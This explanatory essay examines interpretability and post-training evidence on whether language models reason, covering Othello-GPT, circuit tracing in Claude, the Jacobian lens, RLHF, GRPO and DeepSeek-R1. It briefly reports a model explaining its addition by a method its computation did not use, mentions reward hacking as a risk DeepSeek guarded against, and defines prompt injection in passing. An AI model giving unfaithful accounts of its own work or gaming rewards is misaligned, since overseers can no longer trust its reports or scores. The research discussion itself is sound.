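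An Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), shows that a model can represent information during a task without the task depending on that representation. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and set it several tasks. They could read the word "Spanish" from its activations about equally often in all of them. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the network. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was the same across eight passages. A probe would have found "Spanish" in every task but could not have shown that only some of the tasks depended on it.

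An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Continuing a Spanish passage requires some information about its language, so the model must have had that information in another form that the swap did not change.

### Boards, maps and orbits

The best-known early experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on millions of game transcripts, each just a list of the squares where the players had moved. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was almost always a legal move. This held even when they removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training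 data and tested the network on those games, which it could not have memorised.

Li and colleagues trained probes to determine from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to those that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could reach.

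Their probes had to be fairly elaborate because simple linear ones did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the network labels discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This labelling suits the task of predicting both players' moves. Linear probes that looked for these labels worked very well, which suggests that when a probe fails, researchers may have been looking for the wrong thing. Adding a single direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board.

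Othello-GPT modestly fits the working definition of reasoning, because it works out the board from the moves and the legal moves from the board, even in games it has never seen. A later analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), found that many neurons each apply a local rule to work out the board, such as "if the last move was here and these two squares are occupied, this disc has flipped". A model can therefore compute a clear intermediate result from many separate local rules.

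In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a model can give valid directions without having learned an accurate map. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York City. Given a start and a destination, the models nearly always produced a valid route, and a probe could usually recover the taxi's current location. The researchers then tested whether the models recognized when two different series of turns led to the same corner. If the destination is also the same, the same continuations are possible in both cases, but models trained on efficient routes often treated them differently. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. The models also reached their destinations much less often when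 they were forced to make occasional detours.

Models trained on random drives through the city did much better on these tests. They had the same next-token objective, so the difference came from the data. Data from taxis that always take sensible routes rarely include what happens after a wrong turn, and a model can predict such routes well even if its map is wrong in places the taxis seldom go.

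In a 2025 study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other colleagues turned to physics. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted them accurately. Newton's explanation of such orbits is that two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, at a distance r, attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The researchers trained the network a little further to report the force on each planet. If it had already been using something like Newton's law, this should have been easy. Its answers were poor. The formulas that best fitted them made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

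This is strong evidence that the network had not discovered Newtonian mechanics, but weaker evidence that it had no general method. The working definition doesn't require the deepest available theory, and Kepler accurately described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. The formula also changed from sample to sample, which is stronger evidence against a general method. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the network learned heuristics that work for the training task but don't carry over to related ones.

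### From Dallas to Austin

These networks were small and learned only one kind of sequence. The most detailed account of a commercial language model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a substitute for the model's feedforward layers made of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a request for a capital city. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and drew the result as an attribution graph. The graph describes the substitute, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening in the original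 model.

Researchers gave a model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would think of Texas first, but a model might have stored a similar sentence and not needed that step. In a graph of how the model's features affected one another, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

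This is reasoning by the working definition, because the model identified the state as an intermediate step and used it to find the capital. The evidence that it used this step is that a different state led to a different capital. But the graph also contained connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model used both real two-step reasoning and a shortcut in this example.

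Another of their experiments addresses whether such steps are general. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used largely the same features each time, along with a separate group that tracked the language. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. If the model were only looking up stored phrases, it would have no separate parts to exchange in this way.

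*Verbalizable Representations* tested unspoken steps in newer models and on more prompts. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds words that the model is in a position to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation would change the final vector, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a table of numbers J. Apart from a normalisation step, the lens then computes

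word scores = W × J × h

where h is the activation and W is the model's own conversion from final vectors to token scores. The words with the highest scores give a rough reading of what the activation contains. Averaging over many prompts matters because it separates a concept that the model could talk about in general from a word that this particular prompt happens to call for.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, the answer that matched the replacement became the model's top-ranked answer in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both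 Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Such a swap might work only because the direction for "spider" already contains a little of "8", so that swapping in "ant" indirectly inserts "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than the answer swap, as one would expect if the model used the animal before it had worked out the number of legs.

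Neel Nanda, who led the study of clock addition and now heads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered a subtler alternative in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic commissioned. Given a prompt asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might link champagne to a general "Frenchness", separately represent that the answer is a capital city, and add the two together to get Paris without first identifying the country. Nanda thinks this unlikely because, in the middle layers, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the capital. The two swaps should work equally well if the country and capital representations are both mostly Frenchness. The main claims held up when he repeated the core experiments on an open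 model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the alternative may be right in some cases.

The clearest chain of steps came from arithmetic. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49 in a single pass through the network, without writing anything in between. The lens showed 21 reaching the top of the list first, then 42 about eight layers later on a scale of 100, and 49 only in the last layers. Further interventions confirmed that these were the depths at which each number affected the answer. A person would compute the numbers in the same order, using each result to get the next.

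### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that next-token training might keep a model from learning to plan ahead in stories. Rhyming verse is a simple place to look for planning, because a line has to make sense and end on the right sound. A model could write the line without planning and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find Claude 3.5 Haiku doing this when it continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

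Researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break in a poem, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The "rabbit" features also encouraged the model to write "like", which sets up a comparison, earlier in the line, and suppressing them changed the words leading up to the ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. For example, with "green" inserted after a first line about rain, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green".

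*Verbalizable Representations* reports the same effect in a newer model. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

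So a model trained to predict one token at a time can settle on a word several tokens ahead and choose earlier words to suit it. This is less surprising than it sounds, because errors at later tokens during training also shape how the network processes earlier ones. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed the plans or because the model sometimes improvises. These plans are also short, spanning half a line of verse, whereas a novelist must prepare a double agent's betrayal chapters in advance.

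### How a model adds 36 and 59

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that several open models, including Meta's Llama 3, answer simple arithmetic questions by combining many rough rules instead of following a short, exact procedure like the one textbooks give for addition. They traced most of the computation to a small share of neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raise the scores of all the numbers in that range. Another might respond because the result ends in 8. No single neuron is reliable, but many of them raise the score of the correct answer, 158. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a given question, accuracy fell much more than when they switched off others. They call this mechanism a "bag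 of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a robust algorithm and memorisation.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths through the network. One path estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 and a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using the stored fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate only has to be within about five of the correct sum, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

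When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method. The model had presumably learned to add because training pushed it to get sums right, and learned to explain addition from explanations people had written.

A bag of heuristics may still be reasoning. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" are intermediate results, and the model uses both to reach the answer. It is harder to tell whether the procedure is general, because a model could get every two-digit sum right from a memorized table. The best evidence that it is general comes from other kinds of text. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, in lists of costs, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Predicting the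 citation's year involves the same kind of addition, because the year before the journal's first volume was 1959 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Nobody is likely to have stored this citation as a sum. The model has a small piece of arithmetic that it can apply wherever the context requires it, which is more than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. But this arithmetic is less general than the procedure taught in school, which a person can extend to numbers of any length. Rules about particular ranges of numbers don't guarantee this, and they would probably fail on sums outside the familiar ranges.

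### Counting the characters in a line

Some text has a fixed width, with a line break before any word that would run over. To predict these breaks, a model has to track the length of the current line, though it receives tokens rather than individual letters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts them. If lines are 40 characters wide, the current line has 35, and the next word is "morning", adding a space and the word would bring the line to 43, so the model should predict a line break.

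The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running count as a position along a curve in about six dimensions. Astral Codex Ten roughly explains the curve as a compromise. A separate dimension for every count would take about 100 dimensions, which is wasteful, and a single dimension would need finer distinctions than the model can make reliably. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features along the curve to place cells, neurons in animal brains that respond when the animal is at a particular location. Attention heads then "twist" the curve for the current count against the curve for the line width to calculate how much room is left, and the model compares this with the length of the next word. The researchers confirmed the account with interventions and found strings of characters that throw the count off, much as an optical illusion misleads the eye.

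*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal follow-up on open models, found that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks.

The line-break mechanism shows most plainly that a next-token predictor need not work by looking up which token usually follows which. To predict a single token, the model measures, subtracts and compares. These steps meet the working definition of reasoning, since each uses the one before and they work on new text. Many people would still hesitate to call this reasoning. It seems more like seeing that a word won't fit before the margin, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as perception.

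### Two kinds of computation in one model

*Verbalizable Representations* revisited the line-break task to test whether the model could talk about the count. While the model was continuing a passage with fixed-width lines, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap changed the model's answer from "46" to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F", for forty, to "S", for sixty.

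The researchers conclude that the model has a small set of representations that many of its processes can use, and that a much larger amount of routine processing doesn't pass through them. They call this set a workspace, after a theory of how the human brain makes information available for thought and speech. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and whether it can reason doesn't depend on the answer.

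To find out what the workspace is for, the researchers removed much of it by deleting the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the heaviest version of this deletion, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model was almost as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review was favourable, and finding an answer in a given passage. It became much worse at solving analogies, decoding Caesar ciphers and writing sonnets, and Sonnet 4.5 ended up well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written working contained the intermediate results.

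The same treatment changed the model's next-token predictions much less on ordinary text than on the two-step questions. Predicting most tokens evidently doesn't require the workspace, as one would expect if multi-step inferences matter for only a small fraction of tokens and barely affect the average loss. But the researchers also found the workspace in the base model, before any post-training, and concluded that next-token prediction alone is enough to produce it. This is probably the study's hardest result to reconcile with the argument from the objective, though nobody knows how early in pre-training the workspace appears or how large a model has to be to develop one.

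Training can leave shortcuts in place beside a better method, partly because of how a transformer adds things up. Each block adds its result to a running total, so several paths can raise the score of the same token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct link from Dallas raises the score of "Austin" by 1 and the path through Texas raises it by 2. Together they raise the odds of "Austin" over a token whose score doesn't change by a factor of e³, or about 20. The direct link alone would raise those odds by a factor of about 2.7, and the path through Texas alone by about 7.4. Because both paths help, gradient descent tends not to remove the shortcut unless something else, such as weight decay, penalizes it. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths on almost every prompt they examined.

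The difference between the two paths matters on unfamiliar questions. If nobody had ever written about Dallas and Austin together, the shortcut would contribute nothing, and the model would have to get the answer entirely through the Texas path. The same model could therefore answer one question correctly from memory, answer another correctly by inference, and get a third wrong because its shortcut is strong and misleading. For this reason, asking whether a model reasons is useful only if the question specifies the problem.

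### How much the methods miss

The evidence for structured computation in large models relies heavily on cases where the analysis worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of those. Even in successful cases, they think they found only a small part of what the model does. They rightly present the cases as existence proofs. The Dallas example shows that a next-token predictor can learn to reason in two steps, but not how often the model does so.

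Their substitute also fails to reproduce some of the original model's activations, and the graphs represent the difference as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model instead of explaining them, so a graph can miss a step that works by changing where the model attends. In the experiment with opposites, the link between "opposite" and "large" seems to have been such a step. The interventions guard against some of these problems, but they aren't fully independent checks. The way the researchers carry them out guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. The interventions can also be unnaturally large. To turn opposites into synonyms, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength.

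The Jacobian lens has different limitations. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction planted in a text that a model reads) shows up as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to infer that the spider has eight legs. The researchers can't make sense of some readings. The part of the activation that the lens picks out accounts for at most a tenth of the variation, though even a small part can have a large effect. In one experiment, the researchers built a separate probe for each unspoken step, and only 10 to 15 per cent of what it picked up lay in the workspace. The model still relied mainly on that part, since swapping it alone redirected 61 per cent of the answers, while swapping all the rest redirected 28 per cent.

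Nanda was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, but he doubts some of the finer claims about it and expects the lens to produce many false positives. His replication covers one open model so far. It is especially important because Anthropic ran both of the large studies on its own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, judge that current methods are still far from explaining everything language models can do.

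These gaps make negative findings harder to interpret than positive ones. When swapping Texas for California changes the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, the result is hard to explain without an intermediate step. When a swap fails, as it did on about three in ten of the two-step questions with Sonnet 4.5, there are at least two possible explanations. The model may have taken a shortcut that skips the step, or it may have represented the step in a form that the lens can't detect. In a related experiment, failures were most common where the lens had barely detected the original concept, and the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

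## Are current models still trained only to predict the next token?

Only base models are trained solely to predict the next token. The chatbots and programming assistants that most people use go through further stages of training, several of which never compare the model's output with an existing text. The first premise of the argument from the objective, that a language model's training task is to predict the next token, is therefore incomplete for current systems. Correcting it, as Piper did in her reply to Harper, does not settle whether these systems reason. But it raises the empirical question of whether the later training teaches a model to reason or brings out an ability that pre-training had already produced.

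### What each stage scores

After pre-training a model on ordinary text, many developers continue with supervised fine-tuning. They collect examples of good replies and train the model on them with the same loss as in pre-training, so the model is still trained to predict the next token. If a stronger model wrote the replies, researchers call the process distillation.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes a complete reply, the reply receives a score, and the training algorithm makes similar replies more or less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of replies. It gives each reply a number r, usually fitted so that

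P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. A high score means that people would probably like the reply, whether or not it is correct.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many reasoning tasks don't need a model of anyone's preferences, because a program can check the outcome. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run code on tests. Training a model on the results of such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. Developers now often use it, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

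Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model writes four solutions. Each gets a reward of 1 if it ends in 408 and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Solution | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408 | 1 | +1 |
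| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 398 | 0 | −1 |
| 24 × 10 = 240, 24 × 7 = 168, total 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 17 × 25 = 425, minus 24 is 401 | 0 | −1 |

Training raises the probability of every token in the solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. The top two solutions are identical until the total, so their effects on the shared part cancel out, and training makes "408" more likely as the total and "398" less likely. Comparing the two solutions therefore isolates the faulty addition, even though the program checked only the final answers. This works less well for the last solution, which starts well with 17 × 25 but then subtracts 24 instead of 17, because training makes both steps less likely. Over many samples, a useful first step should become more likely overall.

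The arithmetic of reinforcement learning is close to that of pre-training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as guessing and checking, then training on the guesses with a next-token loss weighted by reward. In the earlier three-token example, the slope for the correct token's score was −0.16. The simplest form of reinforcement learning multiplies this slope by the advantage. The slope stays at −0.16 if the token belongs to a successful solution (an advantage of 1) and becomes +0.16 if it belongs to a failed one (an advantage of −1), in which case training lowers the token's score.

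In pre-training, the model learns from tokens in existing text, while in reinforcement learning it learns from tokens it produced itself. There is no single correct next token after "17 × 24 =", because a good solution could begin with 17 × 20, 24 × 10 or 17 × 25.

Reinforcement learning also changes what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose one in ten people who write out 17 × 24 get it wrong. The best predictor of their writing would give the wrong answers a total probability of 10 per cent. Rewarding only correct answers pushes that probability toward zero. The model still outputs one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer estimate how often people write each token.

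The essay *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* compares generating text one token at a time to driving, where the driver makes one turn at a time but has already chosen the destination. It says that after reinforcement learning, there is "no meaningful sense" in which the model is trying to predict a specific token. A reader replied that people who call models next-token predictors know about reinforcement learning, but attribute many of the models' shortcomings to the large role of prediction in their development. This is a reasonable claim about tendencies, and the traces of pre-training in o1 support it.

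Reinforcement learning can also give much more weight to inference. The rare inference that reduced the loss by only 0.0005 bits per token in pre-training can determine whether the reward is 0 or 1 on a problem that requires it.

### What DeepSeek trained, and on what

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this training in unusual detail. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. They asked the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, and rewarded it only for a correct answer and for following that format. The model wrote 16 solutions for each question, and more than five million over the whole run.

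The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its solutions became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although training did not specifically reward either. At one stage it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. The researchers say they did not teach the model how to reason and that it developed these strategies by itself.

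That is true of the reinforcement learning, but the base model had already been trained on a vast amount of text, including examples of people checking their work and changing their minds. The experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can greatly improve a model, but not how much of the improvement came from abilities the model had already learned from that text.

R1-Zero's solutions were also hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It first fine-tuned the model on thousands of example solutions, then used reinforcement learning with a small reward for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned the model again, on about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and finished with reinforcement learning that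 used both checks and reward models.

DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies judged by another of its language models, not directly by people. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better replies. No single objective describes DeepSeek-R1's training, which combined next-token prediction on ordinary text and selected solutions with rewards from automatic checks and from estimates of what people like.

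### Are the solutions already in the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this training lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They gave both models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

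pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark in the study when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved around 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version trained by reinforcement learning.

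Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. As an invented example, suppose a base model solves one problem 20 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 per cent. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve the easier one and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the harder one, while the trained model can solve only the easier one.

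Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding fundamentally new ways of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They limit their claim to current methods and suggest that longer training or more interaction with an environment might do more.

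With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics questions that the models had answered correctly. The base model had answered 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one correct chain of thought. The reply *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) still attributes their result to scoring only the final answer. When it required the reasoning to be correct too, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts.

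Luck probably explains part of the base models' success, but it can't easily explain all of it, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Their starting models for programming had already had some post-training, however, so only the mathematics results compare true base models. The scope of the finding is also disputed. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which largely agrees with Yue and colleagues, notes that others see the pattern only in subjects where the base model was already well trained. It also doubts that such training alone could make GPT-2 an advanced reasoner, which suggests that much depends on the base model.

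If Yue and colleagues are right, models trained only to predict text could already produce correct multi-step solutions, and reinforcement learning made them do so more often. That would be a problem for the argument from the objective, although a sceptic might also take it as a sign that "reasoning models" are less impressive than they look.

### Drawing reasoning out of a base model

If the ability is already there, it should be possible to bring it out without any reinforcement learning. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by changing how they drew text from the model, while leaving its weights alone. They raised the probability of each whole solution to a power α, which makes likely solutions even likelier compared with unlikely ones:

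new probability of a solution ∝ (old probability)^α

This differs from sharpening each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one continuation. The second has a probability of 0.6, divided equally among three continuations, so each of those solutions has a probability of 0.2. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives 0.16 for the first and 0.36 for the second, so the second is still more likely. Squaring the probabilities of complete solutions gives 0.16 for the first opening and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the second, so the first becomes more likely. The method can therefore make an opening that leads to one very likely solution more likely than one that leads to several less likely solutions.

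Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximated the result by repeatedly rewriting a draft. Their program, which never checks for correctness, picks a random point in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based mainly on the probability the model assigns to it.

The sampling method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent on a set of competition problems, while reinforcement learning raised it to 78.5 per cent. On programming problems, the sampling method scored higher than reinforcement learning, at 57.3 per cent against 53.7. It used almost nine times as many tokens as normal sampling. However, simply sharpening each token's probabilities already reached 69.0 per cent on the competition problems, so much of the base model's apparent weakness came from sampling too randomly.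 The comparison may also favour the new method, because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems and barely helped one of the three models even on those.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the ability inside the network. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they found a direction that made the base model take such a step when added to its activations. They then generated text with the base model while running the trained model alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which direction to add.

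For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this intervention closed an average of about 76 per cent of the gap between the base and trained models, though the researchers applied it to only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. The largest base model's score on school mathematics rose from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent for its trained counterpart. Adding a randomly chosen kind of step closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap in the two models they tested this way, and adding random directions made the models worse.

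Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has. There is good evidence that the base models could carry out the steps, but the trained model guided them throughout. Even with this guidance, the two larger base models closed only about half to three-fifths of the gap with the trained model on harder problems. Knowing which step to try next and when to check a result is also part of reasoning well.

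The same procedure closed only 11 per cent of the gap for four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they were trained to predict the next token of its written solutions. Venhoff and colleagues think that distillation gave these models new methods, although they acknowledge that their procedure may have failed to find the right directions. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model could solve problems that its base model could not. In these experiments, next-token prediction on a teacher's solutions seemed to add new ways of reasoning, while training that rewarded correct answers mostly brought out existing ones.

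### When does an improvement count as a new ability?

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Wang and colleagues argue that making single steps more reliable can produce one. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the problem about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the rate for each step to 70 per cent, it solves the problem about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). They tested this with invented systems of algebra, so that the models could not have seen the problems already. They trained the models only on single operations and tested them on problems that needed two to five. The success rate on these longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates for the steps. Some individual skills got worse, because the training maximised the average reward.

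They call a problem beyond a model's ability if the model fails in a large number of attempts, such as 128. But on their own figures, a model with a 0.24 per cent chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27 per cent of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91 per cent of the time. Whether training added an ability or improved an existing one therefore depends on how many failed attempts we require before calling a problem beyond the model. Either way, the difference between 0.24 and 17 per cent matters a great deal to a user who asks once.

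To show how a small share of good examples can spread, Tsilivis and colleagues studied the simple task of multiplying 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. This is easy with a running product but very hard to learn from answers alone. In one experiment, a quarter of the training texts included the running product and the rest had only the answer. After next-token training, a transformer wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and got those answers right. The rest of the time it guessed. When it always chose the most likely token, it gave only the answer and did no better than chance, even after millions of training examples.

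Reinforcement learning soon raised its accuracy to 100 per cent. In the simplest version, the model trains only on its successful answers. Nearly all the long answers succeed but only half the short ones do, so the odds of a long answer roughly double with each round, from 1:3 to 2:3, 4:3 and 8:3. The model had already learned the running product from the text before reinforcement learning began. This supports Venhoff and colleagues' view, but also shows that learning when to use a procedure can turn a model that guesses into one that always gets the answer right. Tsilivis and colleagues assumed that the pre-training data contained correct worked examples, and starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes left the model unable to solve the task.

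A model learns nothing from a problem through reinforcement learning if all its attempts fail. In the 17 × 24 example, four wrong answers would all get a reward of 0, so each would have an advantage of 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

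So a model's limits can change, but in this experiment a teacher supplied the missing ideas. Together, the results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its existing methods more reliably, which can make long problems practical to solve. The models had at most 32 billion weights, and most of the tests were in mathematics. Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on the leading commercial models because they have no access to the base versions.

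### Play-Doh, WD-40 and changed functions

Grzankowski and colleagues (2024) use post-training to argue that language models are more than next-token predictors. They start from the view that a thing's function is what somebody designed it to do, and point out that functions can change. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy because children played with it and the manufacturer then developed and sold it as one, adding colours and moulds.

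Grzankowski and colleagues contrast Play-Doh with WD-40. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water from machine parts, but many people use it to lubricate hinges and remove rust. The researchers find little evidence that the company has altered the basic product to suit these uses, so in their view it is still just a water displacer. They think language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers fine-tune them to answer questions, give advice and make jokes.

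They add that calling a model "just a next-token predictor", rather than just a number cruncher, already relies on this kind of reasoning, because the label is based on developers having adjusted the model's numbers to predict tokens. If developers later adjust the numbers to produce good answers, then by the same reasoning the model's function is to give good answers.

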